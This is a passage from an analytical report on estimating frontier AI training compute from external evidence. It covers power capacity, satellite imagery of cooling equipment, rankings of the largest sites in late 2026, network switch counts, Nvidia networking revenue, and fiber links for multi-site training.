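Take a site that needs 100 MW in total and holds only H100s. With Epoch AI's server overhead of 1.82 and the facility overhead of 1.10 that Pilz and colleagues use for 2025, the number of chips is:

100,000,000 ÷ (700 × 1.82 × 1.10) ≈ 71,000

If all of them worked on one run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization, the training compute would be:

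71,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last row uses the ratio of computing power to electrical power that Epoch AI estimates for Microsoft's Blackwell site in Atlanta.

| Assumption | Chips in H100e | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Server overhead is 2.03 | 64,000 | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
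| The 100 MW excludes cooling and power losses | 78,000 | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The chips are Blackwells | 110,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The server overhead of 2.03 comes from the paper by Pilz and colleagues, while Epoch AI's online documentation for the same dataset gives 1.82. Both cite the specifications of the same Nvidia server. This difference affects the result less than the type of chip, which changes it by about half.

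Analysts also need to know whether a power figure measures IT capacity, total facility capacity or actual use. IT capacity covers computing equipment alone, and Epoch AI puts total facility capacity 20–50% higher. Because IT capacity already excludes cooling, dividing it by the facility overhead would correct for cooling twice. Data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, so putting average use into the formula would undercount the chips by 20–40%.

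Some published power figures are calculated with this same formula, so they are not an independent check on it. For the first Colossus, 200,000 chips × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 is 313 MW, almost exactly the estimate Pilz and colleagues give. Using their estimate to confirm the chip count would therefore be circular. Owners had reported the power of only 15% of the systems in the dataset.

The assumed utilization of 40% suits large runs. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI infrastructure, cites 38–43% for Meta's run on 16,384 H100s. Smaller runs can reach higher utilization, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports 56% for H100 runs on a far smaller scale. Definitions of utilization also differ. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPUs that performed arithmetic at 57.8% of their peak speed, or 46.2% excluding calculations repeated to save memory. The lower figure matches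 the parameter formula.

### What satellite images and permits add

Companies do not announce the power of every site, and some announcements describe what a company hopes to build. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data-center database, explains how to estimate power from images and public records. A large AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. It then divides that figure by an allowance for heat from other sources to get the IT power.

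A building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW by a standard industry rule. Most sites can't be checked this way. Where Epoch had other estimates for comparison, the model's results were 77% to 118% of those values, though Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same cases. Epoch thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

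Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI initially mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, about five times what Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate for the GPU building. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake on a less conspicuous building could go unnoticed. Amazon's standard buildings are a different problem because they have no obvious external cooling but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

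Permits show what a company intends to install. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and capacity of the generators. It may also include blueprints and name the owner. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak power, but it has become a less reliable guide at the largest sites because some have much less backup. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, based on power reports, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

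Images are particularly useful for dating construction. Successive images show when builders clear the land, finish the roofs and install the cooling, so an analyst can tell whether a site could have hosted a run in a given month. Images do not show how the chips are networked or whose job is running on them.

### The largest sites in late 2026

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of operating capacity as of late November 2026. Power means IT power, and the last column is computing power divided by electrical power.

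| Site | Main users | Power | Computing power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 1,210 |

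New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana, ranks second in electrical power but third in computing power. Amazon fills its sites with Trainium chips, which deliver about a third less peak speed per megawatt than the chips at the other four sites. An analyst who assumed New Carlisle used Blackwell chips would overestimate its computing power by about half.

The order can also change within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, still had New Carlisle in first place and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. In the later data, the two sites differ in power capacity by a factor of 1.2, which is within the typical error of an estimate from cooling equipment. Colossus 2's lead in computing power is more secure, because that lead is larger and the site's owner has disclosed chip types and numbers.

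The ranking by planned capacity is different. Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. New Carlisle follows with 1,925 MW, then OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico with 1,750 MW, Meta's Hyperion with 1,632 MW and Colossus 2 with 1,531 MW. In May 2026 Fairwater Wisconsin had about 450,000 H100e, roughly a sixth of what its planned power could support at Atlanta's ratio of H100e to power. Epoch's mid-2026 data showed no chips running at the New Mexico site or Hyperion.

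Plans for large sites are only partly reliable even a few months ahead, as Epoch AI's mid-2026 projections and November estimates show. Epoch expected Abilene to reach about a million H100e by November 1, and it did. Prometheus was due to pass a million in October but had only 770,000 in late November. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to open in mid-November with 990,000, which would have ranked it third, but it is missing from the top five. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July and had about a third more than that by late November. Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started, so projections based on announcements alone would probably be less accurate.

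"Operating" also needs a definition. Epoch AI's cluster database lists a system as existing once Epoch believes that more than 80% of its GPUs are available for training, so a site could have nearly a fifth of its chips out of service and still count in full.

The data-center database is less suitable for measuring the growth of total capacity. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 26% of the world's AI computing power in March 2026 and 46% (90% interval: 30–79%) in December. An increase in coverage from 26% to 46% would raise the database's total by 77% even if nobody installed any new chips.

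A 90-day run on all of Colossus 2 at 40% utilization would use 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, or about 9 × 10^27 with 8-bit. The 16-bit figure is about nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But developers rarely use a whole site for one run. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. They compared peak speed at the best available precision, so their ratio applies to the 8-bit figure. If the ratio still holds, which is uncertain, the largest 90-day run of late 2026 would use around 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

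### Testing the method on disclosed runs

Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published its parameters, training data and hardware. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, and Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours, equivalent to 78 days on all of them. At 40% utilization, those hours come to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% above the 3.8 × 10^25 given by the parameter formula.

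An estimate based on power would have been less accurate. By the formula above, the 24,000-chip cluster needed about 34 MW. An outside analyst who knew this, inferred the right number of chips and assumed a 90-day run would have estimated 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the true figure, mainly because a third of the cluster was not used to train the model.

An estimate based on Meta's whole fleet would have been even further off. Meta said it would have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, according to public figures collected by Pilz and colleagues, but the run used less than 5% of that number. A 90-day run on all 350,000 would give 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, 28 times the actual compute. Part of the gap exists because Meta was still buying those chips when it trained the model.

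The Chinese developer DeepSeek also published the hardware behind DeepSeek-V3, its main model of December 2024. The model's technical report lists 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware estimate is again about 15% too high. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and an analyst who applied 40% utilization to the 8-bit peak would get 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the right answer.

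The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 needed only about 3 MW, far too little to find by looking for large cooling plants. Epoch AI's data-center database generally starts at around 100 MW. Satellite methods would have missed the cluster, even though DeepSeek-V3 was among the best-known models of its time.

DeepSeek did not publish the size of its fleet. Pilz and colleagues think it likely owned 30,000 H20s. If the fleet consisted of those and the V3 cluster's 2,048 H800s, the cluster would be about 6% of it by chip count. Measured in H100e, the cluster's share would be 31%, because the H20s are equivalent to only about 4,500 H100e. Any other chips DeepSeek had would lower both figures.

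With published chip-hours, the hardware formula came within about 16% for both models. In practice, most of the error comes from not knowing how many chips the run used and for how long.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Outsiders usually can't tell where a frontier model was trained. Pilz and colleagues looked for the clusters behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. They found a plausible match for about half and official confirmation for only a third. They found no match for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But xAI had said that it trained Grok 3, the largest of the 25, on Colossus in Memphis.

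Since xAI had also announced the type and number of chips, an analyst could skip several steps of the estimate. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100e at Colossus to September 2, 2024, and the expansion to 200,000 to February 17, 2025, 168 days later and about when xAI released Grok 3. At 40% utilization with 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s running for all 168 days would produce 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If xAI had all 200,000 from the first day, the limit would be 1.1 × 10^27. A more typical 90-day run on 100,000 chips would produce 3.1 × 10^26. These figures differ by less than a factor of four, which is a far narrower range than Epoch's lowest confidence grade allows.

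The site's capacity provides a check on Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4. The site's 200,000 chips would take 51 days to supply that many hours. About 140 days passed between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4, during which Colossus could have supplied around 670 million H100-hours. Epoch's estimate is a little over a third of that, which leaves room for experiments and for serving customers. If the estimate includes pretraining that xAI had already done for Grok 3, those hours came before this period, leaving even more room. The estimate is therefore physically possible, but so is a run more than twice as large. Only information about how xAI divided the site's time could narrow the range.

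The same reasoning would be harder to apply to SpaceXAI, xAI's successor. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Anthropic also rents the original Colossus, so SpaceXAI's ownership of a site no longer shows whose models train there.

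## Network equipment inside the data center

A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, but a developer can use them all for one training run only if the chips can exchange data quickly. That depends on the network fabric, which consists of the switches, cables and optical parts that connect a cluster's accelerators. Companies seldom publish the layout of their fabrics, but they buy many of the parts from suppliers that report revenue. Analysts can therefore try to infer from networking purchases how large a run a cluster could handle.

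### Why training needs a fast network

In a large training run, the developer usually keeps many copies of the model and divides each one among a group of chips. Each copy processes different text and calculates gradients, numbers that show how to adjust each parameter. At every step, the chips combine the gradients from all the copies so that every copy is adjusted in the same way. A chip normally can't start the next step until it has the combined result.

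Suppose a developer trains a 400-billion-parameter model on 16,000 H100s, with each copy of the model split across 128 chips and 16 million tokens per step. By the parameter formula, each step requires 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which takes about 6 seconds at 40% of peak speed. Each chip holds the gradients for about 3.1 billion parameters, or 6.25 gigabytes at two bytes each. With a common method of combining gradients across copies, each chip sends about twice that amount, or 12.5 gigabytes. This takes a quarter of a second over a link that carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Over a 10-gigabit link it takes 10 seconds, so the chips would spend more time waiting than calculating. Developers can avoid some of this delay by sending the first gradients while the chips are still calculating the rest.

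Larger clusters need faster links. If 100,000 H100s shared the same step, the calculation would take only about one second, but each chip would still have to send 12.5 gigabytes.

### Links within a rack and between racks

The chips that share one copy of the model also exchange intermediate results many times during each step. To handle this traffic, designers connect the chips within a server or rack using especially fast links, called scale-up links. Slower scale-out links connect the servers or racks into a cluster.

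*Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes the networks within and between racks at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, which communicate at 1.8 terabytes per second through NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up technology. Links between racks carry 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second. The NVLink figure includes both directions, so a GPU can send 0.9 terabytes per second within its rack, about nine times as fast as to another rack.

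A 72-GPU rack contains the same scale-up links whether it stands alone or belongs to a cluster of 100,000 chips. Only the scale-out network has to grow with the cluster, so only scale-out purchases can show how large the cluster is.

### What a switch count can show

A switch passes data between the cables plugged into it. If a cluster has more chips than one switch has ports, it needs several layers of switches, called tiers. The chips plug into the bottom tier, and each tier connects to the one above.

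In a non-blocking network, all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending it to. This requires every switch below the top tier to have as much capacity going up as coming down, so half its ports face each way. If each switch has k ports, a tier below the top needs one switch for every k/2 chips, or 2/k switches per chip. At the top, all the ports face down, so that tier needs only 1/k. Adding up the tiers gives:

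- two tiers: 3/k switches per chip, for up to k²/2 chips
- three tiers: 5/k switches per chip, for up to k³/4 chips
- four tiers: 7/k switches per chip, for up to k⁴/8 chips

The two-tier limit exists because a top switch can connect to at most k bottom switches, each serving k/2 chips. Each additional tier multiplies the limit by k/2. With 64-port switches, two tiers can connect 2,048 chips and three can connect 65,536. The table shows how many switches 100,000 chips would require.

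| Arrangement of 100,000 chips | Tiers | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| 49 clusters of up to 2,048 chips | 2 | 4,700 |
| Two clusters of 50,000 | 3 | 7,800 |
| One cluster of 100,000 | 4 | 10,900 |
| One cluster of 100,000, with each port split into eight | 2 | 4,700 |

If owners never split ports, the number of switches per chip would indicate the size of a company's clusters, which chip sales alone cannot. A company that bought 100,000 chips and 4,700 switches could only be building small clusters, while one that bought 10,900 switches for the same number of chips would probably be building a very large one.

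Port splitting removes this signal. An 800-gigabit port typically consists of eight 100-gigabit lanes, and an owner can connect each lane to a different place. A 64-port switch then works like a 512-port switch with slower ports. Each chip joins eight parallel networks, each carrying an eighth of its traffic, and two tiers can connect 512²/2 = 131,072 chips. Each network needs 3/512 switches per chip, so all eight need 3/64, the same as an ordinary two-tier network. One cluster of 100,000 chips therefore takes as many switches as 49 small clusters.

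Even without port splitting, an owner can use fewer switches by accepting some blocking, which means giving the network's upper tiers less capacity than the chips could use. Developers can often tolerate this if they arrange the work so that most traffic stays among nearby chips. A low switch count is therefore weak evidence against a large cluster.

### Fairwater's network

Converge Digest, a networking trade publication, reports that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta uses a two-tier Ethernet network that connects GPUs at 800 gigabits per second. The design relies on commodity switches and packet spraying, which spreads each transfer over many paths. Converge Digest adds that the network can grow beyond the traditional limits of tiered designs.

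We can infer fairly confidently from these facts that Microsoft splits ports at Fairwater, if it uses 64-port switches. Without splitting, each bottom switch could connect to at most 63 chips, since at least one port must connect to a top switch, and each top switch could connect to at most 64 bottom switches. Even with severe blocking, two tiers could connect at most 4,032 chips, far fewer than Fairwater has.

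How finely Microsoft splits the ports is less certain. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that each Fairwater GPU building has over 150,000 Blackwell chips, more than the 131,072 an eight-way split can connect without blocking. Microsoft could fit 150,000 by using 293 of the 512 ports on each lower-tier switch for chips and 219 for links to the top tier. Each chip would get about 75% of full speed when all of them send data through the top tier at once. Microsoft could also divide the building into two networks or use switches with more ports.

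Microsoft's own description of the network does not rule out some blocking between pods, which are groups of racks. Microsoft claims a full non-blocking design for each pod but says only that the pods are "interconnected" across the data center. In the same article, Microsoft refers in one passage to a single network of "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs and in another to "tens of thousands" working as one supercomputer.

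With the 293/219 split, 150,000 chips would need about 5,800 switches. An analyst who assumed an ordinary three-tier network would infer 75,000 chips from that switch count, half the true figure.

Counts of optical transceivers are also hard to convert into chip counts, because the number of transceivers per chip depends on the network's design. Transceivers convert electrical signals to light and back, and an optical link needs one at each end. A non-blocking network has one full-speed link per chip at each level, so a two-tier network with optical cables throughout needs four transceivers per chip, and a three-tier network needs six. If copper cables connect the chips to the bottom switches, the two-tier network needs only two per chip. An order for 300,000 transceivers could therefore serve 50,000, 75,000 or 150,000 chips.

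New switch designs could further weaken the link between transceiver sales and cluster size. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switches support both separate plug-in transceivers and co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts next to the switch chip. If customers widely adopt co-packaged optics, sales of separate transceivers could fall while clusters keep growing.

### Nvidia's networking revenue

Nvidia sells NVLink as well as equipment for Ethernet and InfiniBand, two competing technologies for scale-out networks. The table uses Nvidia's figures, including those for July 2025 from Alpha Spread's *Q2-2026 Earnings Call* (2025) and for October 2025 from Constellation Research. The networking figures for April 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 are calculated from growth rates.

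| Quarter ending | Networking revenue | Data-center revenue | Networking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $5.0 billion | $39.1 billion | 13% |
| July 2025 | $7.3 billion | $41.1 billion | 18% |
| October 2025 | $8.2 billion | $51.2 billion | 16% |
| January 2026 | $11.0 billion | $62.3 billion | 18% |
| April 2026 | $14.8 billion | $75.2 billion | 20% |
| July 2026 | $17.5 billion | $89.0 billion | 20% |

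Nvidia's new revenue categories make its networking revenue harder to track. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives no networking figure for the quarter ending July 2026, although Nvidia told investors that networking had grown 18% from the previous quarter. Tom's Hardware lists no figure for the quarter ending October 2026. If networking's share of data-center revenue stayed the same, it brought in about $21 billion of the $107.6 billion total.

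In Nvidia's results for April 2026, networking revenue was up 199% from a year earlier and compute revenue was up 77%. Customers spent about 25 cents on networking for every dollar of compute, up from 15 cents a year earlier. This increase of about 1.7 times almost exactly matches the increase in switches per chip that an analyst would expect if every cluster had moved from two tiers to three. Converge Digest linked the jump in networking revenue to faster deployment of large GPU clusters.

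However, the revenue also includes scale-up equipment. In *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*, Eberly attributes the growth in networking revenue in the October 2025 quarter to NVLink as well as Ethernet and InfiniBand. A customer who replaces eight-GPU servers with 72-GPU racks buys more NVLink equipment even if the cluster stays the same size.

Sales of scale-out products also grew strongly. MarketBeat (2026), an investor news site, reports that InfiniBand revenue more than quadrupled in the year to April 2026, while total networking revenue tripled. In the year to July, revenue from Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet line for AI, grew 2.6-fold, compared with 2.4-fold for networking as a whole. So NVLink was not the only cause of the growth in networking revenue, but an analyst cannot tell how much came from larger clusters without dollar figures for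 each product.

The comparison for the year to April 2026 also exaggerates the shift towards networking, because it starts from a quarter in which networking's share was unusually low. In the year to July 2026, networking revenue grew 2.4-fold and compute revenue 2.1-fold, a gap of only about 13%, compared with 69% in the year to April. Networking's share rose after April 2025 partly because chip sales weakened. Alpha Spread notes that sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, fell by $4 billion in the July 2025 quarter. Without that fall, networking's share that quarter would have been 16% instead of 18%.

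Nvidia's figures also leave out other suppliers' sales. Fairwater's commodity switches run SONiC, open-source software that works on hardware from several manufacturers, so Nvidia's networking revenue may include few of the switches in one of the world's largest clusters. According to MarketBeat, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said Spectrum-X was larger than all its Ethernet peers combined, but that is a vendor's claim and depends on which companies count as peers.

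### Networking's share of the cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the interconnect between servers made up 9–13% of the total cost of developing four notable models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, with staff and experiments counted. Across frontier models, the interconnect averaged 17% of the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run alone.

Both results depend on the assumption that networking makes up 19% of a cluster's price. That figure comes from an estimate for one of Nvidia's H100 reference designs, and another expert put the share at 10–20% for A100 clusters. Hardware made up 47–64% of the four models' development cost, so a 19% share of hardware is 9–12% of development cost, which covers nearly the whole published range. The range therefore reflects differences in staff and energy costs more than differences between networks.

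The reference design also suggests that spending is a less sensitive signal than the number of switches. At 4,096 GPUs, the design needs a third tier, which raises networking's share of the cost only from 19% to 20%. But by the formulas above, a third tier increases the number of switches per chip by two-thirds.

Nvidia's 20% networking share in mid-2026 includes NVLink, whereas Cottier and colleagues count links inside a server as part of the server. Nvidia's share also excludes equipment from other suppliers. Although the two figures look similar, comparing them cannot show whether scale-out networking has become a larger part of a cluster's cost.

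### Does heavy network spending indicate training?

Companies also need fast links to serve large models to customers. Each of Fairwater's racks has 14 terabytes of shared memory, or about 194 gigabytes per GPU. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least six GPUs before counting the memory for users' conversations. Those GPUs have to exchange data over the scale-up links for every token they produce.

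Nvidia's sales fit this explanation. Kress attributed the growth in Blackwell sales in early 2026 to rising demand for inference, and said demand for 72-GPU racks was particularly strong. Counting all the NVLink revenue from those racks as spending on training would overestimate training capacity.

Scale-out links are better evidence of training, because a single copy of a model often fits in one rack, so inference may need little data to move between racks. Microsoft says a Fairwater rack can process 865,000 tokens per second. At about four bytes per token, that is only 28 megabits per second of text, while the rack's 72 scale-out links can carry 57.6 million megabits per second. But some inference systems move large amounts of data between racks, for example when one group of chips processes a prompt and another generates the answer. Owners may also install fast networks everywhere so they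 can switch chips between training and inference as demand changes.

The most useful figure would be the scale-out bandwidth per chip at a named site, measured across the whole cluster. In the earlier example with 100,000 H100s, sending the gradients at 800 gigabits per second would take an eighth of a second, compared with about one second of calculation. At 100 gigabits per second, it would take one second, which could double the length of each step. Low bandwidth would therefore be evidence against an efficient run of that size, but high bandwidth would show only that the site could host one.

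The bandwidth of each chip's link is not enough to determine the speed across the network, because blocking can reduce it at higher tiers. With the 293/219 split, Fairwater's 800 gigabits per second per chip would fall to about 600 if all the traffic crossed the top tier. An analyst would also need the number of chips in the network and the capacity of each tier, which could come from an engineering paper or the site's delivery records.

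Swings in power use could be evidence that a large training run is under way, because the thousands of chips in a training job all calculate at once and then all wait at once. But Converge Digest reports that Microsoft smooths these swings with energy storage, limits on GPU power and extra computing work, which would make them harder to detect from outside.

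## Fiber between data centers

When a site runs out of power or space, a developer can enlarge a training run only by adding chips at another site. The sites then have to exchange data over fiber-optic cable, so orders for fiber between data centers could be an early sign that a company plans to train one model on more chips than any single site can hold.

In October 2024, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft and OpenAI had figured out how to train across data centers. As evidence, he cited more than $10 billion of deals that Microsoft had signed with fiber companies, including Lumen and Zayo, to connect its data centers, and permits that showed digging between some of the sites. He believed that the links joined five regions.

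He did not identify a contract or permit that listeners could check. Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training* repeated the claim without adding evidence. A month earlier, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) had set out the technical case in *Multi-Datacenter Training*. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, and it offered paying readers of that article a list of the telecom companies that would gain most from the construction. This gave the firm a commercial interest in the story, though that doesn't make the story false.

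The step from fiber deals to a working training method depends on four assumptions:

- Microsoft bought the fiber to connect AI sites.
- Only training needs links of this size.
- Microsoft would not have bought the fiber before it had a method that worked.
- Microsoft and OpenAI would use the connected sites for a single run.

### Other explanations for the deals

Later evidence supports the idea that Microsoft wanted the fiber for AI. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated "AI WAN" (wide area network) that links the Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin to each other and to older AI supercomputers. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* adds that this network does not carry general cloud traffic. But neither article mentions the 2024 deals, so some of the $10 billion could have gone to ordinary cloud routes.

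The claim that only training needs such links is much weaker. In the November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive whether the links were a bet on a huge model that would need two regions. Nadella replied that the goal was to combine sites for a large training job, but Microsoft would also use them to generate data and run inference.

Serving users takes little bandwidth. At the rate Microsoft gives for a Fairwater rack, a building with 150,000 chips would produce less than 60 gigabits of text per second. Moving stored data takes far more bandwidth. Microsoft's network connects exabytes of storage, and copying one exabyte takes 2.2 hours at one petabit (1,000 terabits) per second, or 22 hours at a tenth of that speed. A company that often moves or backs up large datasets would want fast links even if it trained every model at one site.

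Reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between. One site can generate attempted answers while another uses them to update the model. Both sites' work could count toward training compute under the European Commission's rule, but the sites only need to exchange text and occasional new versions of the model. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second, so two sites can contribute to one model over a link far slower than a petabit per second.

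Patel's remarks are evidence against the assumption that Microsoft would have waited for a working method. In the same 2024 interview, he compared large technology companies' AI spending to Pascal's wager, because they thought investing too little was riskier than investing too much. A company that thinks this way might well buy fiber on the chance that multi-site training would work. Patel also put Microsoft's capex at up to $80 billion a year, so even if all $10 billion were spent in one year, it would be a modest part of the budget.

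Fiber also takes a long time to install, since a company must get permits and dig trenches before it can lay cable. If Microsoft had waited until the method was ready, it might have had the software years before the links. Telecom companies buy early for similar reasons. In *The AI Revolution and the Physical Internet*, Bryan (2026) cites an analyst who says network providers are securing fiber to protect against uncertain future demand. The analyst was discussing international networks, but the reasoning also applies to routes between data centers.

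Patel was less certain about the method than his main claim suggests. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a run would lose 20% or 50% of its efficiency by spanning several sites, he answered, "This is where you need the secrets." A year later, Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quoted Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud division, as saying of the need to train across multiple regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Although the deals were decent evidence that Microsoft wanted to train across regions, they were poor evidence that it could already do so.

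### Why distance makes training harder

In synchronous training, the usual method, all copies of the model combine their gradients at every step. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had trained all the leading models this way, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Spreading such a run over distant sites causes problems with delay and limited bandwidth.

Light travels through fiber at about 208,000 km per second, so a signal needs at least 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, so a round trip between them takes at least 11 milliseconds. Real routes are longer, and equipment along the way adds delay.

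The slowdown depends on how many exchanges have to happen one after another. In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model on 16,000 H100s, each step takes about 6 seconds, so one cross-country round trip adds less than 1%. But if the chips that share a copy of the model had to make 500 exchanges in sequence during a step, this would add more than 5 seconds between Atlanta and Wisconsin and more than 21 seconds between the coasts. Developers therefore have good reason to keep each copy within one site and send only gradients or parameters over long distances.

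The time needed to send a model's parameters is:

transfer time = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits per second

Patel and colleagues consider a model with 100 trillion parameters, which take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each. They assume companies could soon build links of 5 petabits per second between campuses in the same region, and 1 petabit per second between regions. Sending all the parameters would take 0.64 seconds within a region and 3.2 seconds between regions. The table adds slower links and a smaller model, also at four bytes per parameter.

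| Link speed | 400 billion parameters | 100 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 gigabits per second | 43 minutes | 7.4 days |
| 20 terabits per second | 0.64 seconds | 160 seconds |
| 1 petabit per second | 0.013 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 5 petabits per second | 0.003 seconds | 0.64 seconds |

These times assume the link runs at full speed throughout. The 100-trillion-parameter model is also about 56 times the size that Patel and colleagues give for GPT-4. A single pair of fibers can carry 20 terabits per second, which would be enough to exchange the parameters of a 400-billion-parameter model after every step.

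A slow exchange delays training less if it happens less often. Suppose each step takes 10 seconds and the chips stop working during a 3.2-second exchange. Exchanging after every step makes the run 32% longer, compared with 3.2% if the exchange happens every tenth step. Patel and colleagues therefore expect developers to synchronize often within a campus, less often between campuses in a region, and least often between regions. Sites can differ in size. If one has 100,000 chips and another 75,000, the smaller site can process about 75% as much data per step, and its results get proportionally less weight.

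Less frequent synchronization also reduces the time lost to temporarily slow chips, because the other sites don't have to wait for them at every step. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and merging them can give a worse model than synchronous training would have produced with the same compute. An analyst can't calculate this loss from only the number of chips and the speed of the link.

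Patel and colleagues think delay will be the lasting limit, since a company can add more fiber but can't make light travel faster. That is true for runs that exchange data constantly. When copies of the model exchange parameters only every few minutes, a delay of milliseconds hardly matters, and bandwidth and the quality of the merged model are more serious constraints.

### Why the amount of fiber says little

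Permits and trenching make up most of the cost of a new fiber route on land. Patel and colleagues estimate that laying 1,000 fiber pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200. Companies therefore often lay hundreds or thousands of pairs at once and leave many unused. The number of pairs in a cable partly reflects a guess about demand many years ahead.

The capacity of each fiber pair depends on the equipment at its ends. With one 400-gigabit-per-second transceiver at each end, a pair carries 0.4 terabits per second. An owner can also send many wavelengths of light through the same pair, each carrying its own data. Patel and colleagues give figures of 25.5 terabits per second with 64 wavelengths and 121.6 terabits per second for a more elaborate system with 152. A link of one petabit per second could therefore use 2,500, 40 or 9 pairs, depending on the equipment.

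For sites less than about 50 km apart, cloud companies often use thousands of fiber pairs with simple equipment, because extra fiber costs less than the space and hardware needed to combine many wavelengths. Long routes need amplifiers every 60–100 km and more expensive equipment at each end, so owners try to carry more data on each pair. A short route may therefore contain far more fiber than a long one with the same capacity. Owners can also add wavelengths later, which raises capacity without a new fiber contract.

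A multi-site cluster can need very little fiber. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber sells two data centers 83 km apart as a single GPU cluster. Twelve strands, or six pairs, of Zayo's dark fiber, which the customer lights with its own equipment, connect the two sites. *Scale-across AI*, a case study by the network's supplier, DriveNets, gives a signal delay of about 0.81 milliseconds, which matches a round trip over that distance. At 25.5 terabits per second per pair, the link would carry 153 terabits per second, enough to send all 400 billion parameters of a model in less than a tenth of a second.

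Telecom companies usually count fiber miles by the strand, so a mile of cable with 100 strands counts as 100 fiber miles. WhiteFiber's link has about 620 fiber miles by this measure. Microsoft says it added over 120,000 in a year, nearly 200 times as many. Microsoft spread that fiber across the United States, so the total can't be used to determine the capacity between two particular sites. If 120,000 fiber miles were all on one route, they would provide 2,000 strands over 60 miles or 171 strands over 700 miles. At a typical 20–60 terabits per second per pair of strands, the 700-mile route would carry between 1.7 and 5.1 petabits per second.

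Microsoft's two accounts also differ on how much of this fiber is new. *Infinite scale* calls all 120,000 miles new, but *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says Microsoft built some of the cables recently and acquired others years ago. An analyst who counted all 120,000 miles as recent purchases would therefore overestimate those purchases.

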